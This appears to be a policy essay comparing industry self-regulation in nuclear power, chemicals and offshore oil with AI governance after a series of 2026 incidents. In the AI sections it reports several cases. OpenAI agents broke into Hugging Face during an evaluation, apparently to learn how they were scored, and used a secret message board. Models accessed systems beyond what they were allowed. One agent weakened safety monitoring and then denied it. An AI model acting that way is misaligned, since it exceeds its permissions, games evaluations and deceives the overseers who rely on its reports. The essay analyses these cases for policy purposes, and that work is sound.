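In 1980, US reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated by running constantly at full power. Since the early 2000s, the figure has been around 90%. This is encouraging because a plant that runs steadily has fewer emergency stops, but it is an indirect measure of safety. The figure also rose because owners refuelled faster and closed some of their worst plants.

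Government regulation and public protest deserve some of the credit along with INPO. The government tightened its rules and enforcement after 1979, before a Republican Congress pushed back in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. The article attributes whatever safety culture the industry had to earlier protests against plants such as Diablo Canyon in California. To oppose a plant credibly, activists had to learn enough engineering and law to identify its particular faults. The system still failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

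Public support did not track how well reactors ran. The regulator approved no new reactors between the accident and 2012. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010 and 44% did in 2016, although American reactors ran about equally well in both years. By 2025, support was back at 61%. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and changing energy prices probably influenced these swings more than INPO did.

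INPO's practice of keeping its plant ratings confidential may also limit how much trust it can win. Confidentiality helps operators to be candid with inspectors and lets executives use the ratings to embarrass one another without alarming nearby residents. But it also prevents people outside the industry from using the ratings to judge whether their local plant has improved. They can read the regulator's own inspection findings, but few do.

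### When one company's accident lowers its rivals' value

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The public soon also blamed American chemical companies that had never operated in India. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry in the US fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, except those living within a few miles of a plant.

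Barnett and King describe this shared reputation as a kind of commons, like a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest. They measured it by following the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They compared each company's share price five days after an accident with the price they would have expected without it. If a share was expected to rise by 0.5% but fell by 0.6%, the accident's estimated effect was a loss of 1.1%.

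| When the accident happened | Average loss for other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the industry's new safety code | About 1.1% |
| After the code | Negligible |

After Bhopal, an ordinary accident, such as a factory fire, cost a rival company 1.1% of its value, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. Over the whole period, the companies that had the accidents lost a similar share on average, about 1%.

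The fall in losses after 1989 suggests that the new code, Responsible Care, calmed investors. The figures are noisy, since the analysis explains only 1–2% of the variation in share prices. Barnett and King also tested whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found no clear sign of it. More tellingly, losses were smaller when the company that had the accident belonged to the programme. Membership did not protect a company from the effects of other companies' accidents.

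Barnett and King think better communication was the reason. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, advertised heavily and improved the industry's emergency advice service. One city manager who had toured a local Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, though he did not expect any industry to be safe all the time. If investors expected the public to react more calmly, they had less reason to sell, whether or not the plants were cleaner.

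### A code without penalties

The US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. It specified management practices but not how far companies must reduce pollution. Each company graded its own progress and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish one another.

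Large companies cut their pollution for many reasons, so King and Lenox compared each company's emissions with what plants of the same size and type would usually emit. They used federal records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, gave the most poisonous chemicals more weight, and tracked whether each company moved above or below the usual level.

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they did not improve faster than non-members afterwards. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the study does not establish that the programme made members worse. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. A member could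 therefore truthfully advertise a large reduction in pollution even though Responsible Care had made no measurable contribution to it.

Companies chose whether to join, so comparing members with non-members could hide a real benefit if the companies with the hardest problems were the most eager to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join the programme but would not directly clean up its plant in Louisiana, so they could look for the effect of membership at the Louisiana plant. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution. In some versions of the analysis, it raised members' toxic air pollution by 7–9%, about as much as pollution usually fell in a year.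 The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't teach a company how to clean up another, which is doubtful.

Industry self-regulation may work better against accidents than against pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examined accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that members' plants had considerably fewer of them. This is plausible because an explosion can destroy the company's own factory, while much of the harm from a chimney falls on other people. A voluntary code may work best where it teaches companies how to prevent something they already want to avoid.

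King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The programme had no outside certification until 2002. Research on lawsuits supports their argument. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, found that after high-profile environmental lawsuits, other companies in the same industry reduced their chemical releases. These companies evidently took the risk of being sued next seriously. Their financial performance also worsened, probably because reducing pollution is expensive.

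### The oil regulator that the US split and rejoined

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, recounts that BP's rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. This made the company seem safe, but the figures mostly reflected everyday hazards. A company can prevent slips and sprains without maintaining the equipment that prevents an explosion. In 2005, a blast at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety instead of the control of major hazards.

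On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 people and led to the worst offshore oil spill in US history. A few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members surveyed on the rig had said that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

The government first dealt with a conflict of interest. One agency, the Minerals Management Service, had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and enforced safety. The Interior Department gave each job to a separate body. It also required every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system. The operator must identify what could go wrong, write procedures for it, train its staff, review changes before making them and undergo regular audits. The aim is to make the company look for the hazards of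 its own well, not just follow standard equipment rules. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, had fought this approach for years.

The commission also recommended an oil industry version of INPO. Bill Reilly, its co-chairman, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The model did not transfer easily because the oil industry, as Petroleum News noted, is more fragmented and varied than nuclear power. Oil companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute. The commission had warned that the institute's lobbying made it an unreliable source of safety standards.

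Evaluations of the reforms were mixed. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not dealt with long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) reported real but uneven progress across the industry. Blowouts on this scale are so rare that their absence since 2010 is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

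The government has since undone some of the changes. In 2019, the Interior Department relaxed a well-control rule, dropping a plan for government-approved bodies to certify critical equipment and accepting other independent checkers. It tightened the rule again in 2023. On 10 July 2026, it ordered the leasing and safety bureaus to merge. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps revenue collection separate and leaves the safety regulations in force. It argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's work, and that the disaster's root causes were failures by companies, not the old agency's structure.

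That is only partly right. The commission's chief counsel traced the technical failures to management errors by the companies, but also found the old agency's rules inadequate and its staff poorly trained to judge the risks. Splitting an agency doesn't train its inspectors, so the order has a point about structure. But an official responsible for both leasing and safety will still have a reason to avoid delaying leases. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* objects to this conflict. When the department announced the plan in April, some lawmakers had reservations, some supported it and others appeared unfamiliar with it, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026). Sixteen years after the spill, at least some of the attention that led to the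 split seems to have faded.

### When fear leads to a more dangerous substitute

The public's reaction to an accident is a poor guide to how much harm it did. Barnett and King cite psychological research showing that a train crash can kill many people without causing wide alarm, because people understand trains. A small mishap at a nuclear waste store or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of something worse to come. That alarm is sometimes reasonable, since a near miss can reveal a serious danger. But a government that responds only to alarm will put too much effort into unfamiliar risks and too little into ordinary ones.

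Shutting nuclear plants in response to an accident can also harm public health. In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut its nuclear plants after the stricter inspections that followed Three Mile Island. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near those coal plants, and babies born in the worst-affected areas seem to have weighed less. Germany decided to close all its reactors after Fukushima. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution, mainly from burning more coal, killed about 1,100 people a year.

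Fear was not the only reason American utilities stopped building reactors, although Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* blames accidents for ending nuclear power's promise for a generation. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. A regulator may be right to close a badly run reactor, but a government that closes a plant has to ask what will replace it. If coal replaces it, the smoke will cause deaths that rarely make headlines because they are scattered among thousands of hospitals.

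### What AI has in common with nuclear power

AI researchers often turn to nuclear power for ideas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on borrowing the nuclear industry's licensing agencies, liability law and incident reporting. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in an Oxford study called *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary safety programmes can be useful for AI too. Some of their recommendations are for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and others are for national regulators.

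The nuclear example only partly supports them. King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care: nuclear power had fewer companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and a government body could punish anyone who cheated. Frontier AI also has few companies, but it does not clearly meet the other two conditions.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI in the US |
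|---|---|---|
| Companies | 26 operators when the spill commission studied them | A handful at the frontier, with others some months behind |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Who pays for a serious accident | The operator's insurers, then every reactor owner | No comparable shared fund |
| Power to stop unsafe activity | A permanent regulator | No permanent safety regulator with this power |
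| What inspectors check | A plant that stays where it is | Software that can change and spread |

Competition matters because a safety ranking shows a chief executive which rivals are weak. A utility with its own territory gained little from a neighbour's trouble, but an AI developer might hope to win customers from a company that had just had an accident, and that hope could outweigh its fear of sharing the blame. A separate RAND study of security rules in seven fields also concludes that voluntary commitments are unlikely to be enough, given the competitive pressure on developers.

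*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), another RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology more broadly. Both have civilian and military uses and take great expertise and resources to develop, and some people think that either could cause a global catastrophe. The comparison is weaker on control, because inspectors can count fuel rods and detect weapons tests, whereas the end product of AI development is a file. Vermeer's nuclear case is about stopping the spread of weapons, so it is less relevant to running a reactor safely. It still suggests that inspecting a model would be harder than inspecting a control room, as INPO does, though the data centres that train models are easier to find than the models themselves.

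Aviation uses a method that depends less on a fixed site. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to penalise them, and those who report promptly get some protection from punishment by the aviation regulator. AI developers could report near misses to a similar body, which would share the lessons with their rivals without naming the company that reported them. As with INPO's private rankings, this might make AI systems safer without giving the public any reason to trust a particular company.

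## How public distrust affects the rules for AI safety

The AI incidents of 2026 did much less damage than the disasters that changed the rules for nuclear power, chemicals and oil. But they came when most Americans already doubted AI companies. By early December, the largest developers had signed a safety accord at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating two of them, and California had sued OpenAI. Distrust probably contributed to all of this, though it is hard to say how much, because a government has good reason to respond to a break-in whether or not voters are angry.

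### From the break-in to the first deadlines

The main events ran in this order:

- **2 June:** OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* proposed national rules for the most capable AI systems. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it came a day after a White House order on advanced AI, and alongside a draft bill from two members of Congress, one from each party.
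- **July:** OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them.
- **August to October:** Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed further cases of models reaching systems they should not have touched.
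- **29 September:** President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the break-in.
- **October:** The FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It had opened the investigation in the summer.
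- **3 November:** Democrats won control of Congress. They plan a large number of AI bills from January and want AI executives to testify, according to Pandey.
- **16 November:** California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).
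- **3 December:** The White House published the accord's first deadlines.

The order of events doesn't establish what caused what. Washington was already working on federal rules in June, so the break-in cannot have started that effort. The FTC opened its investigation months before the midterms, which rules out the election results as its cause. Share prices are even weaker evidence of cause. Nvidia's shares fell 13% in one week of November, but its chief executive left that same week after a scandal unrelated to model safety.

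The wording of the accord is firmer evidence. It includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely describes what had happened over the summer, so those incidents are very likely the reason for the clause. It is harder to tell whether public distrust had any further effect, although the Associated Press described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI.

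### What the companies agreed to

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the document, whose formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company should then have four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

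1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes what it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these people.

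Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

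The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since accepted.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A published timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
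| Minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to review compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will hire its own, as Vale hired the inspectors who certified the Brumadinho dam, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public what the auditors find. The nuclear industry's inspectors also keep their ratings private, but that industry has a regulator that can close a reactor.

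The signatories and their allies already disagree about what the accord means. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety and seemed to consider the matter settled. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

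### Does distrust produce binding rules?

The midterms gave politicians a strong reason to regulate. In an NBC News exit poll cited in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". According to Pandey, some populist Republicans are keen to join in. The accord allows for stricter rules later, as it states that it "may make sense to codify these steps".

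However, the events of 2026 had little influence on existing binding laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers California, New York and Illinois, which have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. California passed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's governor signed that state's law in December 2025, both before the break-in and the midterm campaign.

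A Democratic majority may not be enough to pass a federal AI law. Trump opposes new AI legislation, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the outgoing House, dismissed an earlier bipartisan report on AI law as "rendered obsolete" by the technology's progress. The accord could make a law less likely for a while, because opponents can argue that Congress should first wait to see whether the audits work.

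Political scientists have a more general reason to doubt that public distrust will shape the rules. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 policy questions and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while organised interests and the wealthy had much more influence. But AI has become an election issue, unlike most of the questions they studied, and lobbying works best on questions that voters aren't following.

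Courts may act sooner than Congress. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which relies on a California law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though its agents acted autonomously. If the courts agree, every developer will have a new legal reason to contain its agents, without new legislation. But judges are supposed to apply the law regardless of public opinion, so a victory would be poor evidence that distrust shapes the rules. Distrust matters more when an elected attorney general decides whether to sue.

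So far, public anger has led to promises, hearings and investigations much more often than to new safety laws. The new Congress will be a fairer test, because the politicians who campaigned on the issue will have to decide what to put in their bills.

### Competing with electricity bills and jobs

Those bills might have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. People can be furious with AI companies over electricity, jobs or their children's use of chatbots, and legislators who respond to that anger may feel that they have dealt with AI.

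The best evidence for this worry comes from a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults that the research group Social Change Lab ran in early 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38, while human extinction came last by a long way at 14. The scale appears to set the most motivating harm at 100, so the scores are not percentages of people who would act.

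Lawmakers seem to have similar priorities. According to Duball, most of the states' recent efforts focus on narrower subjects, particularly chatbots and automated decisions about people. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over what ChatGPT had told vulnerable users, including children (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after campaigning for a moratorium on data centres. A parent has good reason to rank these problems above a disaster that may never happen, but they may take up attention that catastrophic risk would otherwise get.

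*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) is often cited on whether present concerns distract people from extinction risk, but it tested the reverse. Some of its 10,800 American and British participants saw stories about AI catastrophe. The stories made them more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms, contrary to critics' fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from discrimination or misinformation. The experiment didn't test whether a campaign about electricity bills makes voters or legislators forget about extinction.

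Still, some evidence suggests that the concerns can coexist. By the end of the Social Change Lab trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, although most of the harms they read about were not catastrophic. Stanciuc also mentions polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. The NBC exit poll cannot separate the concerns because it asked about AI and data centres together, so voters angry about their water supply would have given the same answer as those afraid of rogue agents.

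Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent, suggesting that a law that starts with chatbots and children might later expand. Much of the pressure for the Act followed the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen large amounts of content about suicide and self-harm on social media. The Act also covers many other harms, gives a regulator powers over platforms' design, and lets ministers extend its scope. But the British regulator already had the general power to demand risk assessments from platforms. A state law that only requires chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine gives a regulator very little to build on.

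### When a company warns about its own product

Amodei has done more than any other chief executive to put catastrophic risk on the agenda, and has drawn a good deal of suspicion for it. Amodei opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September 2026, then proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plan would give the government power to block risky training, and would require risk assessments and outside tests. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

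Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Part of the charge is plausible. If the required tests cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a challenger with revenue of $40 million would spend half. More than four in ten Americans already suspected that AI companies propose rules mainly for their own benefit, so Sacks was speaking to a receptive public.

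The waiting period does not fit the charge well, because a company trying to protect its lead would not normally ask for a rule that restrains the companies with the strongest models first. Amodei said in August that controls on the frontier developers would let the rest of the industry catch up, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*. Even if there are reasons to be sceptical of the tests, the delay would put Anthropic at some disadvantage.

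Support from rivals has not removed the suspicion either. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the September call. A group of chatbot subscribers took this as a sign of collusion and sued on 18 September, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Someone who trusted the companies would have taken it as a sign that the danger was real, because competitors rarely agree to slow down. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, whatever their motives, since customers end up with fewer or worse products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The suit represents only the people who brought it, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against joint warnings.

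A separate dispute in August concerned whether the warnings had caused the public's distrust. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that a company that keeps mentioning safety reminds people of danger. By the 1930s, according to research by the historian Richard Popp, airline advertisements avoided mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie and killed 270 people.

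This point about advertising is reasonable, but it doesn't transfer well to AI. An airline can keep quiet about safety because a government agency certifies its aircraft and licenses its pilots, and passengers know that someone else checks. No agency certifies frontier models. If the developers stopped talking about the danger, the public would lose one of its main sources of information about it. The bomb over Lockerbie would also have ruined confidence in Pan Am even if the company had never advertised its security.

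Amodei's own explanation is that AI suffers from a "crisis of trust". In his view, people think companies and governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and he accepts that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He thinks curing cancer would help rebuild trust, but advertising about it would not.

The available polls cannot settle the argument, though they give some help.

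| Finding | If warnings caused the distrust | If broken promises caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew found that concern about AI jumped in 2023, then levelled off | Fits the jump, since AI leaders signed a statement on extinction risk that year | Fits poorly, since few promises had yet had time to fail |
| Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years, then fell | Fits poorly, since leaders were giving warnings throughout | Fits, if people grew tired of waiting |
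| A five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years | Fits poorly | Neutral |

The jump in 2023 is still ambiguous, because many people also first used ChatGPT that year. The Gallup pattern would also fit a third explanation, that the incidents themselves frightened people. Chatbot use has grown but confidence has not, which is a problem for Amodei's explanation, since many people evidently find AI useful and still distrust its makers. Amodei could reply that conveniences such as writing emails faster are not the benefits the companies promised.

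Nobody seems to have shown people the same warning attributed to Amodei, to a university scientist or to no one, and then asked how much they trust Anthropic and whether they support the rule it proposes. Social Change Lab tested which harms move people to act, but not how trust changes when the company responsible for the harm describes it.

A company's warnings to prospective investors are hard to dismiss as marketing, because frightening buyers does not usually help it sell shares. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites. Even this warning is partly self-interested, since listing everything that might go wrong protects a company against later lawsuits. But the law punishes false statements to investors in a way that it does not punish false statements in essays.

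### What happens to companies that admit incidents

Public distrust could also lead companies to disclose less. If each disclosure brings headlines and subpoenas, a manager who finds an embarrassing incident has a reason to classify it as one that needn't be disclosed. Vykhrest (2025) takes the opposite view in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, arguing that a company builds trust by disclosing its failures before anyone else does and destroys it when a leak exposes them. The argument is based on Vykhrest's years of work in online safety, not on measurements.

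A comparison of recent cases gives Vykhrest's argument some support.

| Case | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic's own report, October 2026 | Police in Philadelphia criticised the delay, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |
| The breach of an Australian Medicare portal | The government learned of it about three months later | The prime minister called it "completely unacceptable" |
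| OpenAI's neglected safety warnings | Leaked emails, September 2026 | California sued seven weeks later, over the Hugging Face break-in |
| Meta's policy allowing romantic chats between its chatbots and children | A leak, 2025 | Hearings in Congress |

The leaks led to worse consequences than the voluntary disclosures, but they also exposed worse conduct. Ignoring a warning is more blameworthy than discovering that a model misbehaved, so California might have sued OpenAI even if the company had published the emails itself. The FTC made little distinction between leaks and voluntary disclosures. It subpoenaed Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, including some that the companies had disclosed voluntarily.

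OpenAI was still publishing new cases of misbehaving agents in the second half of October, after months of bad publicity, which is evidence against a strong chilling effect on disclosure. But Pandey cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these are presumably trivial, but outsiders cannot check which ones the companies have chosen to leave out, and any fear of the public would affect that choice.

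SB 53 offers a partial remedy. The incident reports it requires are exempt from California's public records law, so a company can report an incident to officials without disclosing it to its critics. Officials will publish anonymous summaries. American pilots use a similar confidential reporting system, but the state that receives developers' reports can also penalise them, so developers have less reason to be candid. The public must also trust officials to read the reports properly.

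### Moving somewhere with fewer rules

At the September meeting, Trump predicted that data centres would become "very popular", but suggested that continued opposition would force them "to go overseas or other locations". TechRadar objects to Amodei's plan on the similar ground that no other country would have to follow it. If either is right, an angry public could drive AI development to places that supervise it less.

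Some data-centre construction is nearly certain to move. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity, according to Stanciuc. The most important of these is Texas, where the outgoing governor had already ordered a halt to data-centre permits in September and where planned sites include one of 6,400 megawatts intended mostly for Anthropic. But the other 55% is in states that are not expected to restrict data centres, so a developer refused in Texas has many other places to build before it considers leaving the country.

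Rules about models are much harder for a developer to escape. A company with its headquarters and staff in San Francisco remains subject to California law even if it moves its computers from Texas to another state or to the Gulf. It also needs American customers, and a government can regulate what companies sell in its market wherever they trained the model. No developer in the cases here moved its research abroad to avoid a safety law, but this may be because the existing laws are mild. A law that let officials block training would give companies far more reason to leave, and a company that trained abroad might keep a dangerous model for internal use and never sell it in the US.

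Foreign competition is the more serious form of the objection, because a Chinese developer can benefit from an American delay without relocating. The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump told reporters that he saw little reason to cooperate further because America was ahead. A developer with a six-month lead would lose a third to a half of it during a single waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and more if it had to wait for every new generation. Whether the delay is worth the lost lead depends on what the developer does with the time.

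### What the rules would actually prevent

Safety researchers worry about people using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer systems, and about models escaping their developers' control. SB 53 deals with these risks directly, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, through routes such as weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. The table compares the law's main provisions with the researchers' concerns.

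| Provision of SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Risk it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | The company chooses its own thresholds |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Loss of control and stolen models | Most categories require an injury or death |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Dangerous models that the public never sees | Officials cannot order the company to stop |
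| Protect employees who report catastrophic dangers | Dangers that managers conceal | The strongest protections cover staff who work on risk |

The incident provision shows that a sensible law can miss an event that frightens people. The Hugging Face break-in would fall outside most of the law's categories because nobody is known to have been hurt. One category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents' secret message board qualifies. A case disclosed in October, in which an OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so, looks like a better fit.

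GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains why SB 53 demands so little. Legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to avoid this problem by requiring companies to produce evidence that later laws can use, and by letting officials check the companies' claims. The approach came from an expert report that California had commissioned, not from a campaign by voters.

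Hinojosa's proposed moratorium in Texas is much more plausibly a product of public distrust. It would stop data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. These laws would respond to real complaints from people living near the sites, but none would concern what a model can do. The moratorium might slow AI development for a while by making computing power scarcer, but it would delay careful and careless developers equally. Once the laws had passed, a company could open its data centre and train any model it liked.

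The accord falls between the two. Its first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and its ban on unintended hacking applies to the July break-in more clearly than SB 53 does. But unlike Texas's water laws, the accord carries no fines, and a developer that ignores it can expect at most uncomfortable questions from its own directors.

Vykhrest warns that rules written in a crisis tend to be blunt, citing Germany's 2017 law on illegal online speech. The Democrats' bills could avoid this by borrowing from work that began before the crisis, such as SB 53's reporting duties, and adding what it lacks: auditors the developer does not choose, and an official who can stop a dangerous training run. Amodei has asked for something close to the second addition. A legislator who distrusts his motives could still reasonably adopt the idea and write the details without Anthropic's help.
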